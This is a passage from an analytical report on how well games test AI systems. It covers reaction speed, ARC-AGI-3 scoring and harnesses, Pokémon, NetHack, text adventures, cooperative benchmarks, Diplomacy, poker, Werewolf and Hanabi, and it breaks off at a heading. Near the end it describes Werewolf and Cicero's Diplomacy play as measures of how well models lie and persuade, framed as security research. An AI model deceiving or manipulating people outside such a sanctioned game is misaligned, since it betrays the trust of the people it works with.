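Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model produces before it acts, and Δt is the delay in seconds. A model that reasons for 640 tokens acts ten seconds late on any computer. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70% of tasks when the environment paused, 30% under the Token Clock and 14% in real time. So hardware explains part of the drop, but much of it comes from the model writing too much before it acts.

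Pausing a game while the model chooses a move is a reasonable way to test whether it understands a moving scene. This still tests some timing, because in a paddle game the player must predict where the ball will be when the paddle gets there. But if Super Mario Bros. is paused for each move, nothing changes while the player thinks, just as in chess, so a score on it can't support the claim that video games test quick reactions.

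### Agents built for real-time play

Agents can be trained to act fast enough. ByteDance's Lumine (late 2025) processes an image of the screen five times per second, issues keyboard and mouse commands 30 times per second, and reasons in words only when necessary. After training on recordings of people playing the open-world game Genshin Impact, it completed a storyline about five hours long. Luo and colleagues also describe NitroGen (2026) and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), each of which plays several commercial games with a single trained network.

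Another approach has a slow model direct a fast one. *Acting by Intent, Reacting by Sight* (2026) pairs a main model that plans with a second vision-language model that reacts without reasoning first. On 17 games, its low-effort version made more progress than the VISTA harness at high effort and took less than a fifth of the time per action. Pan and colleagues used the slow model only between games, when GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions for it. These instructions raised Jev's average from 13.5 to 24.2.

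A model can also write a program that plays for it. In *AutoPILOT* (2026), a general model without special training writes such programs while the game runs, and the previous program stays in control until the next one is ready. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, Tong and Zhang (2026) found that even strong models struggle to write such programs across 16 games. But when Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run code, its success rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. On the rotating keyboard, its script found and clicked each key within 200 milliseconds. The agent as a whole reacted in time, but Astra's role was to work out what the script should look for, and the script detected the keys.

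### Screens and cameras

Astra's script used template matching, which slides a stored picture of an object across the screen to find the closest fit. This works well in games because a program draws the objects, and in many two-dimensional games it draws an enemy with the same pixels every time.

A camera records the same object slightly differently each time. Dim light adds random specks, movement blurs edges, and a white cup looks yellow under one lamp and blue under another. Modern three-dimensional games have shadows, fog and reflections, but their images come straight from the software, without a dirty lens or faulty sensor to distort them. Researchers could add such defects to a game, but none of the benchmarks described here include them.

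Games also contain a limited set of objects, and designers usually make the important ones easy to notice. Enemies stand out from the background, for example, because players would complain if they didn't. In a real kitchen, the important object may be a clear glass on a clear glass shelf or a gadget the system has never seen.

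## How well do video games test planning, memory and learning unknown rules?

An agent that sees everything on the screen and reacts in time may still not know what to do next. Suppose a player finds a locked door five minutes into an adventure game and an unmarked lever an hour later. The player then has to remember the door, guess that levers in this game open doors, and decide whether walking back is worth the risk.

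A game tests planning, memory and rule learning together if it is long, partly hidden and unexplained. Early choices in a long game matter much later, so the player has to plan. The player also has to explore, remember what has gone out of view, and experiment to learn the rules. Players can't plan without some idea of the rules, which they can only learn by remembering what earlier experiments showed. At most 11 of the 100 AI GameStore games require any memory, so that collection hardly tests the three skills together. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of games made to test all three.

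### One level of Locksmith

The best-known ARC-AGI-3 game is code-named ls20. Tim Scarfe calls it the Locksmith game and walks through it at the start of his interview with the Tufa Labs team about its competition entry.

A new player sees patches of color on a square grid, with no text, stated goal or list of controls. They press an arrow key and a small block moves, so they probably control it. A bar at the edge of the screen shrinks with every move, so moves are probably limited. One corner shows an angular symbol, and a box elsewhere on the map contains the same symbol, rotated. The player moves the block to the box but can't get in.

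While wandering around, the player steps on an odd-looking tile, and the symbol in the corner turns. This suggests that the symbol is a key, the box is a lock, and the tile turns the key. The player keeps stepping on the tile until the two symbols match, then returns to the box and gets in, which starts the next level.

Later levels add tiles that change the key's color or shape, and objects that refill the bar. The player has to work out which tiles to visit, how many times and in what order, before the moves run out. The game therefore shifts from mostly discovery in the first level to mostly planning with what the player has discovered.

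### How the Foundation built the games

In *AI's Achilles Heel*, a 2025 Scientific American interview from the launch of a preview, Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, explained the reasons for using games. A question with a single answer can't test planning or exploration. Popular video games can, but models' training data may include a great deal about them, agents can master them by brute force over billions of simulated steps, and developers tend to build their own knowledge of a game into their agents.

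The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small studio to make new games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game's screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Players can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nothing moves until the player acts, so the games don't test timing.

The games rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program that could solve both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

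Software then played the games at random to make sure that nobody could get far by luck. The limit was one win in 10,000 attempts at a level, but the designers allowed more lucky wins on the first level, which serves as a tutorial. Random play wins the first level of Locksmith once in 355 attempts.

There are 135 games in three sets:

| Set | Games | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone |
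| Semi-private | 55 | The Foundation, to test commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The Foundation, to score its yearly competition |

The public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones, which use many mechanics that don't appear in the public set. Academic researchers usually have access only to the public set. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that writes programs to model unknown environments, reports results on all 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total.

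### What "human" means in the scores

The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and had ten people try each game. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The Foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. Six or more finished many of the games, but a typical person may not be able to finish them all.

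The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. It excludes people who got stuck, so an average person would score well below 100%.

### How the scoring works

An agent gets credit for finishing a level in few actions. Only actions in the game count, so it may think for as long as it likes and use any tools it has. If h is the human baseline for level l and a is the agent's number of actions, the score for the level is

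$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Squaring the ratio penalizes wasted actions heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions. The limit of 1.15 prevents a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

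Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, with unfinished levels counting as zero. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games, which the Foundation calls relative human action efficiency.

An invented example with five levels shows how this works:

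| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 48 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Never finished | 0 |

$$E = \frac{1(0.25) + 2(1) + 3(0.25) + 4(1) + 5(0)}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%$$

The agent finished four of the five levels and scored 47%. If it had finished all five but taken twice as many actions as the baseline on each, it would have scored 25%. A middling score can therefore mean either that an agent finishes every level using too many actions or that it solves the early levels well and then gets stuck.

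Counting actions in the score greatly changes which methods do well. Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview with StochasticGoose, which used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and then tried those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. According to Scarfe, this approach did far worse once the organisers began to score efficiency.

The measure does not include the cost of thinking. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost about $26,000 in September, or roughly $475 per game. The human testers got through about nine games per session, at a cost of around $20 per game.

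### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In a seven-level game, about the average length in the public set, a model that matched people on the tutorial and then got stuck would score 1/28, or 3.6%. So the models tested at launch either failed most of the tutorials or wasted many moves on them.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly from July. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%, as The Decoder reported. A model would get that score if it finished every level with 1.8 times the baseline number of actions, or if it matched people on the first three or four of seven levels and then failed.

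In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost of about $19,000, with a "provider adapter" that also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra tended to turn each game into a set of logical rules and to invent its own shorthand to track the state.

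GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by mid-November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The Foundation published its end-of-year results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

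The Foundation's competition has stricter conditions. Entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so they can't use the largest commercial models. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. A $700,000 prize for a much higher score remains unclaimed.

| Date (2026) | System | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
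| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's agent system | Public | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs | Its own, offline | Fully private | 72.56% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

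Some of the rise may come from training aimed at this kind of game. Developers can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them without seeing the hidden ones, and the Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Even so, models went from failing tutorials to outplaying the human baseline within six months, on games their developers hadn't seen.

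### Is the harness part of the player?

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, which raises the question of what the benchmark measures. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the 99.9% score to the harness, the software around the model.

The Foundation had argued for something similar in its paper. It wanted to measure the general intelligence of AI systems, but a clever harness may contain a good deal of human intelligence. People solve these games the first time they see them, without external tools, and the Foundation expects that a truly general AI will not need special help either.

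It also had evidence from an experiment in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let the model run code to search its own history. The model could evidently see the screen and operate the controls, but on another game it scored 0% both with and without the same harness.

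NVIDIA takes the opposite view, that the model is only one component of an agent. In August, NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a system it had developed to let a coding agent work unattended for a long time. AVO gives the model tools and a persistent memory, and a supervisor program steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA had previously used AVO to speed up software for graphics processors. With Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%, using 12% fewer actions than the VISTA harness.

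NVIDIA presents this as an improvement from 30% to 100%. But the 100% is on the public games, while the 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the harder semi-private games, so the harness probably added less than 70 percentage points. A perfect public score is also weak evidence on its own. To show this, the Foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

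OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the best argument for counting at least some of the harness. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at two-dimensional puzzles. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol kept a record of its actions and any short notes it had written, but not the plans behind its moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

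A person in that position would have to work out Locksmith again before every key press. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI presumably ran this comparison on the public games, since the Foundation keeps the others private. That would also explain why Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness in this comparison but 7.8% on the leaderboard.

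François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the point. The Decoder quotes him as saying that settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and any customer can use them. This seems like the right rule, because a harness that stores the model's reasoning adds no information about locks, keys or tiles, while an instruction to look for a matching symbol gives the model part of the solution.

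By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate score, and Constantin's headline goes too far. Sol had much the same two aids but scored only 38.3%, apparently on easier games. So although the aids removed an obstacle, most of the difference between the two scores must come from the model.

Much like EBR-bench, the standard score still shows how well a model manages when it can keep only its own notes. Under those conditions, more reasoning raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon trails Astra by 20.5 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 points when both have an adapter, so the standard scores suggest a much larger difference in how well the two models learn rules.

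Competition entrants have reached different conclusions about how much to build around a model. In the June round, ARC Prize (2026) gave first place to an early version of the Tufa Labs system, which turned each game's state into Python variables and let a small open model write code to inspect them. The team found that the model performed worse with hand-made tools and better when it could improvise. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, credits a score of 75.56 to many small choices rather than any single one. That system tested its guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its score comes from the contest's running leaderboard, so it isn't directly comparable with the winner's final 72.56%.

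Even the way a harness reports an error can cause what looks like a failure to learn. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested eight small language models on positions from Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Connect Four and Othello. When a model chose an illegal move, the harness added the move and an error message to the transcript. On average, this made the models more likely to repeat the move, apparently because they copied text they had just seen. Telling them not to repeat it had no effect, but describing the error without naming the move removed most of the problem. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and one of them showed the opposite effect, so larger models may not have this weakness.

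### Longer games: Pokémon and NetHack

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person a few minutes, so it tests rule discovery better than long-term memory. The first Pokémon games take a person 25 to 30 hours.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earned three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red after about 35,000 actions. An older Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became one of the first language models to finish a Pokémon game when it completed Pokémon Blue on a stream run by an independent developer. It took 813 hours, and a second run took about half as long. OpenAI's o3 finished Pokémon Red in 18,184 steps, and in August 2025 GPT-5 finished it in 6,470 steps with a similar set-up. OpenAI said in a July 2026 post that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a later version, Pokémon FireRed.

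| Run | Result | Help supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Three badges, about 35,000 actions | Notes, a tool for walking to a chosen spot |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Finished in 813 hours, then about 406 | A text map drawn from the game's memory, helper agents for routes and boulder puzzles |
| o3, Red | Finished in 18,184 steps | Notes, data from the game's memory |
| GPT-5, Red | Finished in 6,470 steps | Much the same as o3 |

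Only the last two rows are comparable, because a step can be one button press in one harness and several in another. The help also removed some of the parts of the game that are hardest for a model, such as remembering the map. Gemini's developer changed the harness during the first run, after seeing where the model got stuck.

The models had also read about Pokémon, which must have helped but sometimes misled them. In the remake of Pokémon Blue, the player has to bring tea to thirsty guards. Gemini was playing the original, which has no tea, but spent many hours looking for it. A player who had learned the rules only from the game would not have made this mistake. Finishing Pokémon is good evidence that a model can pursue a goal for hundreds of hours, but not that it can work out the rules of an unknown world.

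A walkthrough helps less in NetHack, where the player descends through about 50 dungeon levels that the game generates anew each time. Death is permanent, and a potion that heals in one game may blind the player in the next. Paglieri and colleagues included NetHack in BALROG, a suite of six games for language models released in 2024. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored about 1.5% on NetHack.

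The 1.5% is an estimate, based on records of human games, of how likely a player who had got as far as the model was to win. It isn't the share of the dungeon the model got through. Few people ever win NetHack, so even a decent game gets a low score.

The failures were more informative than the score. Models that could say, when asked, that eating a rotten corpse in NetHack can be fatal still ate rotten corpses during play and died. Only playing the game tests whether a model can apply a rule it can state at the right moment, a thousand moves later. All these models are now several generations old, so BALROG's first results don't show what current models can do.

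### When an agent writes a program that plays

Models can also write a program to play a game instead of playing it themselves. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, a way to connect to it and an empty file. Each agent could experiment with no time limit and had to write a program that played without further help from any model. The researchers then tested the program on maps or random starting conditions that the agent hadn't seen.

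The three main games were an unpublished roguelike (a dungeon game in the style of NetHack), StarCraft II, and an open-source version of Civilization.

In the roguelike, programs written by Claude Opus 4.8 won 39% of games, those by Claude Fable 5 won 84.8%, and those by GPT-6 Astra won 97.9%. In StarCraft II, the built-in opponent cheats at its highest setting. At that setting, Fable's programs lost every game, while Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games. Astra's Civilization programs won all 48 games against a single normal opponent.

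Much of these programs' success comes from what the agents learned by playing the game. Agents that had to write the roguelike program in one go, without trying the game, won at most 27% of games on average. Being able to play added 10 to 78 points, depending on the model.

In some recorded sessions, the agent's work is recognizable as research. In one Civilization session, five newly built settlers had each died after a turn. The agent attributed the deaths to enemy attacks and twice built escorts, which didn't help. It then found a log entry showing that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. It changed its rule to build settlers only when there was a food surplus, replayed the same game, and confirmed that the next settler survived.

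That agent's finished program nevertheless won only 2 of its 16 test games. Another agent worked for about 190 hours and wrote some 300 versions, but won no test games. Agents also often failed to check their work. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that the agent chose to end, it never tested the final program on a new starting condition.

Such a win can't show that the model sees or reacts well, because the programs read the game state directly and run at the speed of ordinary software. It also doesn't show how quickly the model learns, since an agent can replay the game hundreds of times, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts every action from the start. In StarCraft and Civilization, the agent may also draw on years of published strategy, which isn't possible with the unpublished roguelike.

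Astra's programs are narrow, like the hand-written car-racing programs that Togelius complained about in 2016. Those it developed against StarCraft's Elite opponent won at most one of six games against the highest setting. Its best Civilization programs won every game at first, but only 74% of decided games when the conditions changed, mainly because they handled a second opponent badly.

In 2016, a person had to write the rules, so a win reflected the programmer's intelligence. Here the AI system itself wrote winning programs for three very different games. The result is evidence of a general ability to investigate a game and turn the findings into working software. To test planning or memory during play, researchers would have to test the model without letting it write a program first.

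## How well do video games test language and social reasoning?

The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no text and no other players, so even a perfect score on them is no evidence that a system can follow a story or work with a stranger. In other video games, players may read instructions, signs and stories, or give commands, such as typing "take lamp" in an adventure game. They may also talk to other players to agree on a plan, ask for help or mislead a rival.

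Most video game benchmarks test some reading and little or no conversation. Single-player games are the easiest to restart and score, but their characters recite lines written in advance and the player usually answers by picking from a menu, so these games don't test persuasion. Testing conversation requires a partner who understands whatever the player says. A human partner costs money, plays in real time and behaves differently from one game to the next. An AI partner is cheaper, but the player's score then depends on which AI is used.

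Social reasoning here means inferring what others know, want and will do. It often involves conversation but doesn't have to. For example, a goalkeeper uses it to guess where a striker will shoot. At most six of the hundred AI GameStore games require much social reasoning.

### Text adventures

Zork, first released in 1977, is played entirely in text. The player reads descriptions and types commands to explore an underground empire and bring its treasures back to a trophy case. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the commercial version, Zork I, in 40 runs of up to 500 moves. On average, the models earned about 10% of the game's points. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 of 350 points, or roughly 20%. Neither detailed instructions based on the game's manual nor extra reasoning made a visible difference.

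Most of the failures Gerrits describes look like mistakes of memory and planning rather than failures to understand English. ChatGPT kept returning to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude dropped its lantern in a maze to mark its path, then walked into a dark area without a light. In another run, it left its treasures behind so it could fit up a chimney, reached the trophy case with nothing to put in it, and went back down through a trap door that locked behind it.

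The low scores are also hard to interpret because the study has no human baseline. A run ended when the character died, whereas people playing Zork normally save the game and try again. Gerrits suggests that the models' limits are probably a difference in kind that larger models won't remove, but five runs per setting are weak evidence for that.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 adventure games from Infocom, the publisher of Zork I. Models again had a limit of 500 moves, and they could return to any earlier point in the game. The study measured progress by essential puzzles and milestones because the games' own points often reward exploration, so its percentages aren't comparable with the Zork study's.

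| Model | No hints | With the official hint booklets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |

The booklets contain graded and often cryptic hints, so a model has to find the right one and work out how it applies. The hints helped a lot, which suggests that the models read well enough and, without help, got stuck mainly on the puzzles and on remembering what they had done. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed.

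All these models are now at least a generation old. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first model to solve a ten-room adventure that the post's author had written in April. The player has to find three keys, and the hardest puzzle involves a rotating room controlled by a crank in the next room. One small game played through its author's own harness is weak evidence, but it does count against a permanent limit.

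Text adventures test conversation very little. Zork lets the player address a character, as in "troll, give me the axe", but the program recognises words only by their first six letters and has no way to represent politeness. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* describes a text world whose characters remember what the player has done and each have a hidden trust score for the player. In one run, GPT-5.4 found a signet ring in a barracks, returned it to the captain and asked for a recommendation to join the Watch. The captain's trust reached the required 75, completing the task in 14 of the 50 turns allowed. The project ran 13 models 650 times for under $100. It is presented as a proof of concept, and reaching a fixed trust score is much easier to define than earning a person's trust.

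### Cooperation without words

In the video game Overcooked, players share a cramped kitchen and must prepare meals quickly without getting in each other's way. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built a simplified version for AI research in 2019. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. They can't talk, so each has to guess from the other's movements who will fetch the next onion.

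The researchers trained some agents only with copies of themselves. These agents cooked very efficiently together, but did much worse with a person. Suppose two copies have learned to always walk clockwise around the counter. A person who walks the other way blocks the agent, which has never had to step aside. The researchers then recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and trained a new agent with that network as its partner. In a test with 60 people and five kitchen layouts, the new agent was a better teammate than the agents trained only with copies of themselves.

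Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, tests larger groups. In one of its games, Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean, but cleaning earns nothing and eating apples does. Everyone is better off if some players clean, and each player is better off if someone else does it. The test works like this:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on the game in any way they like.
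2. They place some of these agents among background players that the agents have never met, such as players who clean only if others do.
3. The score is the average reward of the agents being tested.

The second version of Melting Pot has over 50 games and more than 250 scenarios that test agents with unfamiliar companions. DeepMind found that these companions exposed weaknesses that were not apparent from the agents' training scores. But the companions are also programs, and players cannot explain their actions to each other, such as why they have stopped cleaning the river.

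### Teammates who can talk

Several newer benchmarks let language models coordinate by chat. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduced MineCollab, in which models cook, craft or build together in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with blocks. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, a paper on the same benchmark, reports that performance fell by up to 15% when tasks required clear and detailed communication.

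*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing world, where they have to complete a joint task over more than 50 rounds. Each agent has its own role and abilities, such as mining or guarding, and can't see what the others are thinking. The best of the four models tested completed 52.0% of the tasks. Agents misunderstood one another, forgot who was supposed to do what, and lost track of shared plans. The four models were fairly small or old for September 2026 (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and a version of DeepSeek R1), so the leading models may do considerably better.

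A team can succeed without cooperating, because one capable agent may do all the work while the others contribute nothing. Shu and colleagues therefore trace which actions made later ones possible, and measure the share of the team's actions that contributed to the outcome. If a team makes an object in 200 actions but only 80 of them contributed to it, the share is 40%.

In October, four AI agents worked as a team to beat Minecraft (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). Their only instruction was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the enemy at the end of the game. They divided the work among themselves, recovered each other's lost items and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths.

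This is strong evidence of long-term planning but weaker evidence of conversational skill. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and sent 229 chat messages, about one message for every twelve programs, although they also shared a memory. All four agents were also the same model, so each had a partner that approached problems in much the same way.

In KradleBench, released in November 2026, models and an expert human play Minecraft together. GPT-6.2 Astra led overall, but the human won in combat, possibly because of how the agents take part. Kradle, which runs the benchmark, offers a toolkit for building Minecraft agents. The game sends the agent its position, health, inventory, nearby blocks and chat messages as text, and the agent replies with a ready-made command, such as one to collect a block, or with a short program. The agent gets an update when it takes damage or someone speaks, and can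 ask for one every five seconds.

The toolkit is older than KradleBench, which may use a different setup. If the setup is similar, the agents don't need to recognise anything on a screen, but they can easily lose a sword fight while deciding what to do. The human's win in combat would then fit what other benchmarks show about slow models in live games. Astra's overall lead is harder to interpret as evidence of social skill, since a player can be excellent at gathering and building without being a good teammate, and a single expert is a narrow human baseline.

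### Negotiation in Diplomacy

The games that demand the most conversation are tabletop games. In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. They then write down their moves, which all take effect at once. There are no dice, and an attack on an equal force fails unless another unit supports it, so a player without allies can make little progress.

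Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, was the first AI system to play the full game at a high human level. It joined a language model to a separate planning program:

1. From the board and the conversation so far, it predicts what each player is likely to do.
2. The planner revises these predictions, taking into account what each player stands to gain, and chooses Cicero's own move.
3. The language model writes messages that fit this move and the moves Cicero hopes its partner will make.
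4. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or give away too much.

The second step is the most interesting. A planner that assumes everyone plays perfectly will misjudge people, and one that only imitates people will repeat their mistakes. Cicero's planner compromises by giving each possible move a probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where τ(a) is how likely a person would be to make move a, Q(a) is the score the player can expect from it, and λ sets how closely the prediction sticks to human habit. Suppose people in a neighbor's position keep their word 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, the weight on attacking grows by a factor of e, from 0.20 to 0.54, against 0.80 for keeping the promise. The predicted chance of an attack is then 0.54/1.34, or about 40%.

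Cicero entered an online league anonymously and played 40 games against 82 people, sending 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with the 14.3% each of seven players would get from an even split. It finished in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

Diplomacy is a much better test of social reasoning than Zork or Clean Up, but Cicero's win doesn't prove that it was a good negotiator. Meta's researchers had also built a program that outplayed people in the version of Diplomacy without messages. For a 2024 study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between people and Cicero. They concluded that it won mainly through strategy and was still poor at deception and persuasion. A Diplomacy score therefore mixes strategy with negotiation, much as a Minecraft score does. Having the same system play with and without messages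 would help separate the two.

### Bluffing and finding the liar

Google added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. Both games involve deception, but of very different kinds.

A poker player can bluff well without any insight into the opponent. Take the last round of betting, and suppose the player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The pot is P and the player bets B. If a share b of these bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins P + B when the bet is a bluff and loses B when it isn't. Calling and folding are equally good when

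$$b(P+B) = (1-b)B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{B}{P+2B}$$

A poker player can get strong results without reading the opponent, although reading them helps the player win more if they make mistakes. For example, when a player bets the size of the pot, one in three of those bets should be a bluff, regardless of the opponent. Carnegie Mellon's Libratus used similar calculations to beat four top professionals in 2017 at the same two-player form of poker that Game Arena uses.

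Werewolf depends far more on talk. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) describes it as a contest in which an uninformed majority, the villagers, has to identify an informed minority, the werewolves. Each night the werewolves kill a villager, and each day everyone argues and votes someone out. The werewolves know who their allies are and have to hide it. The benchmark shows how well a model lies and spots lies, so it also serves as security research, as The Decoder notes.

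A win rate in Werewolf means little without the player's role. Imagine a game with two werewolves and six ordinary villagers, in which everyone votes at random and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number. After the first night, five villagers remain. There is a 2/7 chance that the first vote removes a werewolf, in which case the villagers go on to win with probability 7/15. Otherwise their chance is only 2/15. Altogether,

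$$\frac{2}{7}\times\frac{7}{15} + \frac{5}{7}\times\frac{2}{15} = \frac{8}{35} \approx 23\%$$

In this version, a 60% win rate is worse than chance for a model playing as a werewolf, while 40% is fairly good for one playing as a villager. Special roles, such as a villager who can check one player each night, would change what counts as a good win rate.

### Shared understanding in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players work together to lay out five colors of cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player holds their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. Players may not talk freely, but they can spend one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one color or one number in a teammate's hand.

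A good player learns more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose the red 1 is on the table, and a teammate points to one card and says it is red. The deck has three red 1s, two each of the red 2, 3 and 4, and one red 5. If the player can see no other red cards, nine possibilities remain, and two of them are the red 2 that is needed next, a chance of 22%. But why would the teammate spend a hint on a useless card? If they would always point out a playable card and would point out an unplayable one only 10% of the time, the chance becomes

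$$\frac{2 \times 1}{2 \times 1 + 7 \times 0.1} \approx 74\%$$

The player can now reasonably play the card without having seen its number. That advantage comes entirely from a belief about how the teammate thinks, so this is about as pure a test of social reasoning as any game offers, and it needs no graphics and almost no language.

### Boards against screens

Diplomacy, Werewolf and Hanabi contradict the premise that board games exercise few skills, if "board games" includes everything people play at a table. Whether a game uses a board or a screen is a poor guide to how much social reasoning it requires:

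| Test | Form | Free conversation? | Who else plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Video game | No | AI or people |
| Melting Pot | Video game | No | AI |
| AgentWorld | Video game | Yes | AI |
| Cicero's league | Board game | Yes | People |
| Poker in Game Arena | Card game | No | AI |
| Werewolf in Game Arena | Party game | Yes | AI |
| Hanabi | Card game | Fixed hints only | AI, sometimes people |

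Running on a computer doesn't make these games video games. Cicero played Diplomacy on a website, and Game Arena's Werewolf is also played on computers. But if that were enough, computer chess would be a video game too, and this report couldn't treat video games and board games as separate categories to compare.

Some video games test what table games test and add more. Players of Among Us, for example, have to notice who left a room while they were busy with something else, remember it, and later convince the others of what they saw. Players in a text game of Werewolf have no such evidence to argue over. Video games may well still be the broader class in principle, because they can combine social reasoning with a moving world. But most video game benchmarks so far don't combine the two, and some of the best tests of negotiation and shared understanding are still table games, so a researcher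 who wants to measure general intelligence has no good reason to leave table games out.

Togelius predicted in 2016 that game benchmarks would come to include social skills. They have, though partly by going back to the table.

### Partners who aren't human

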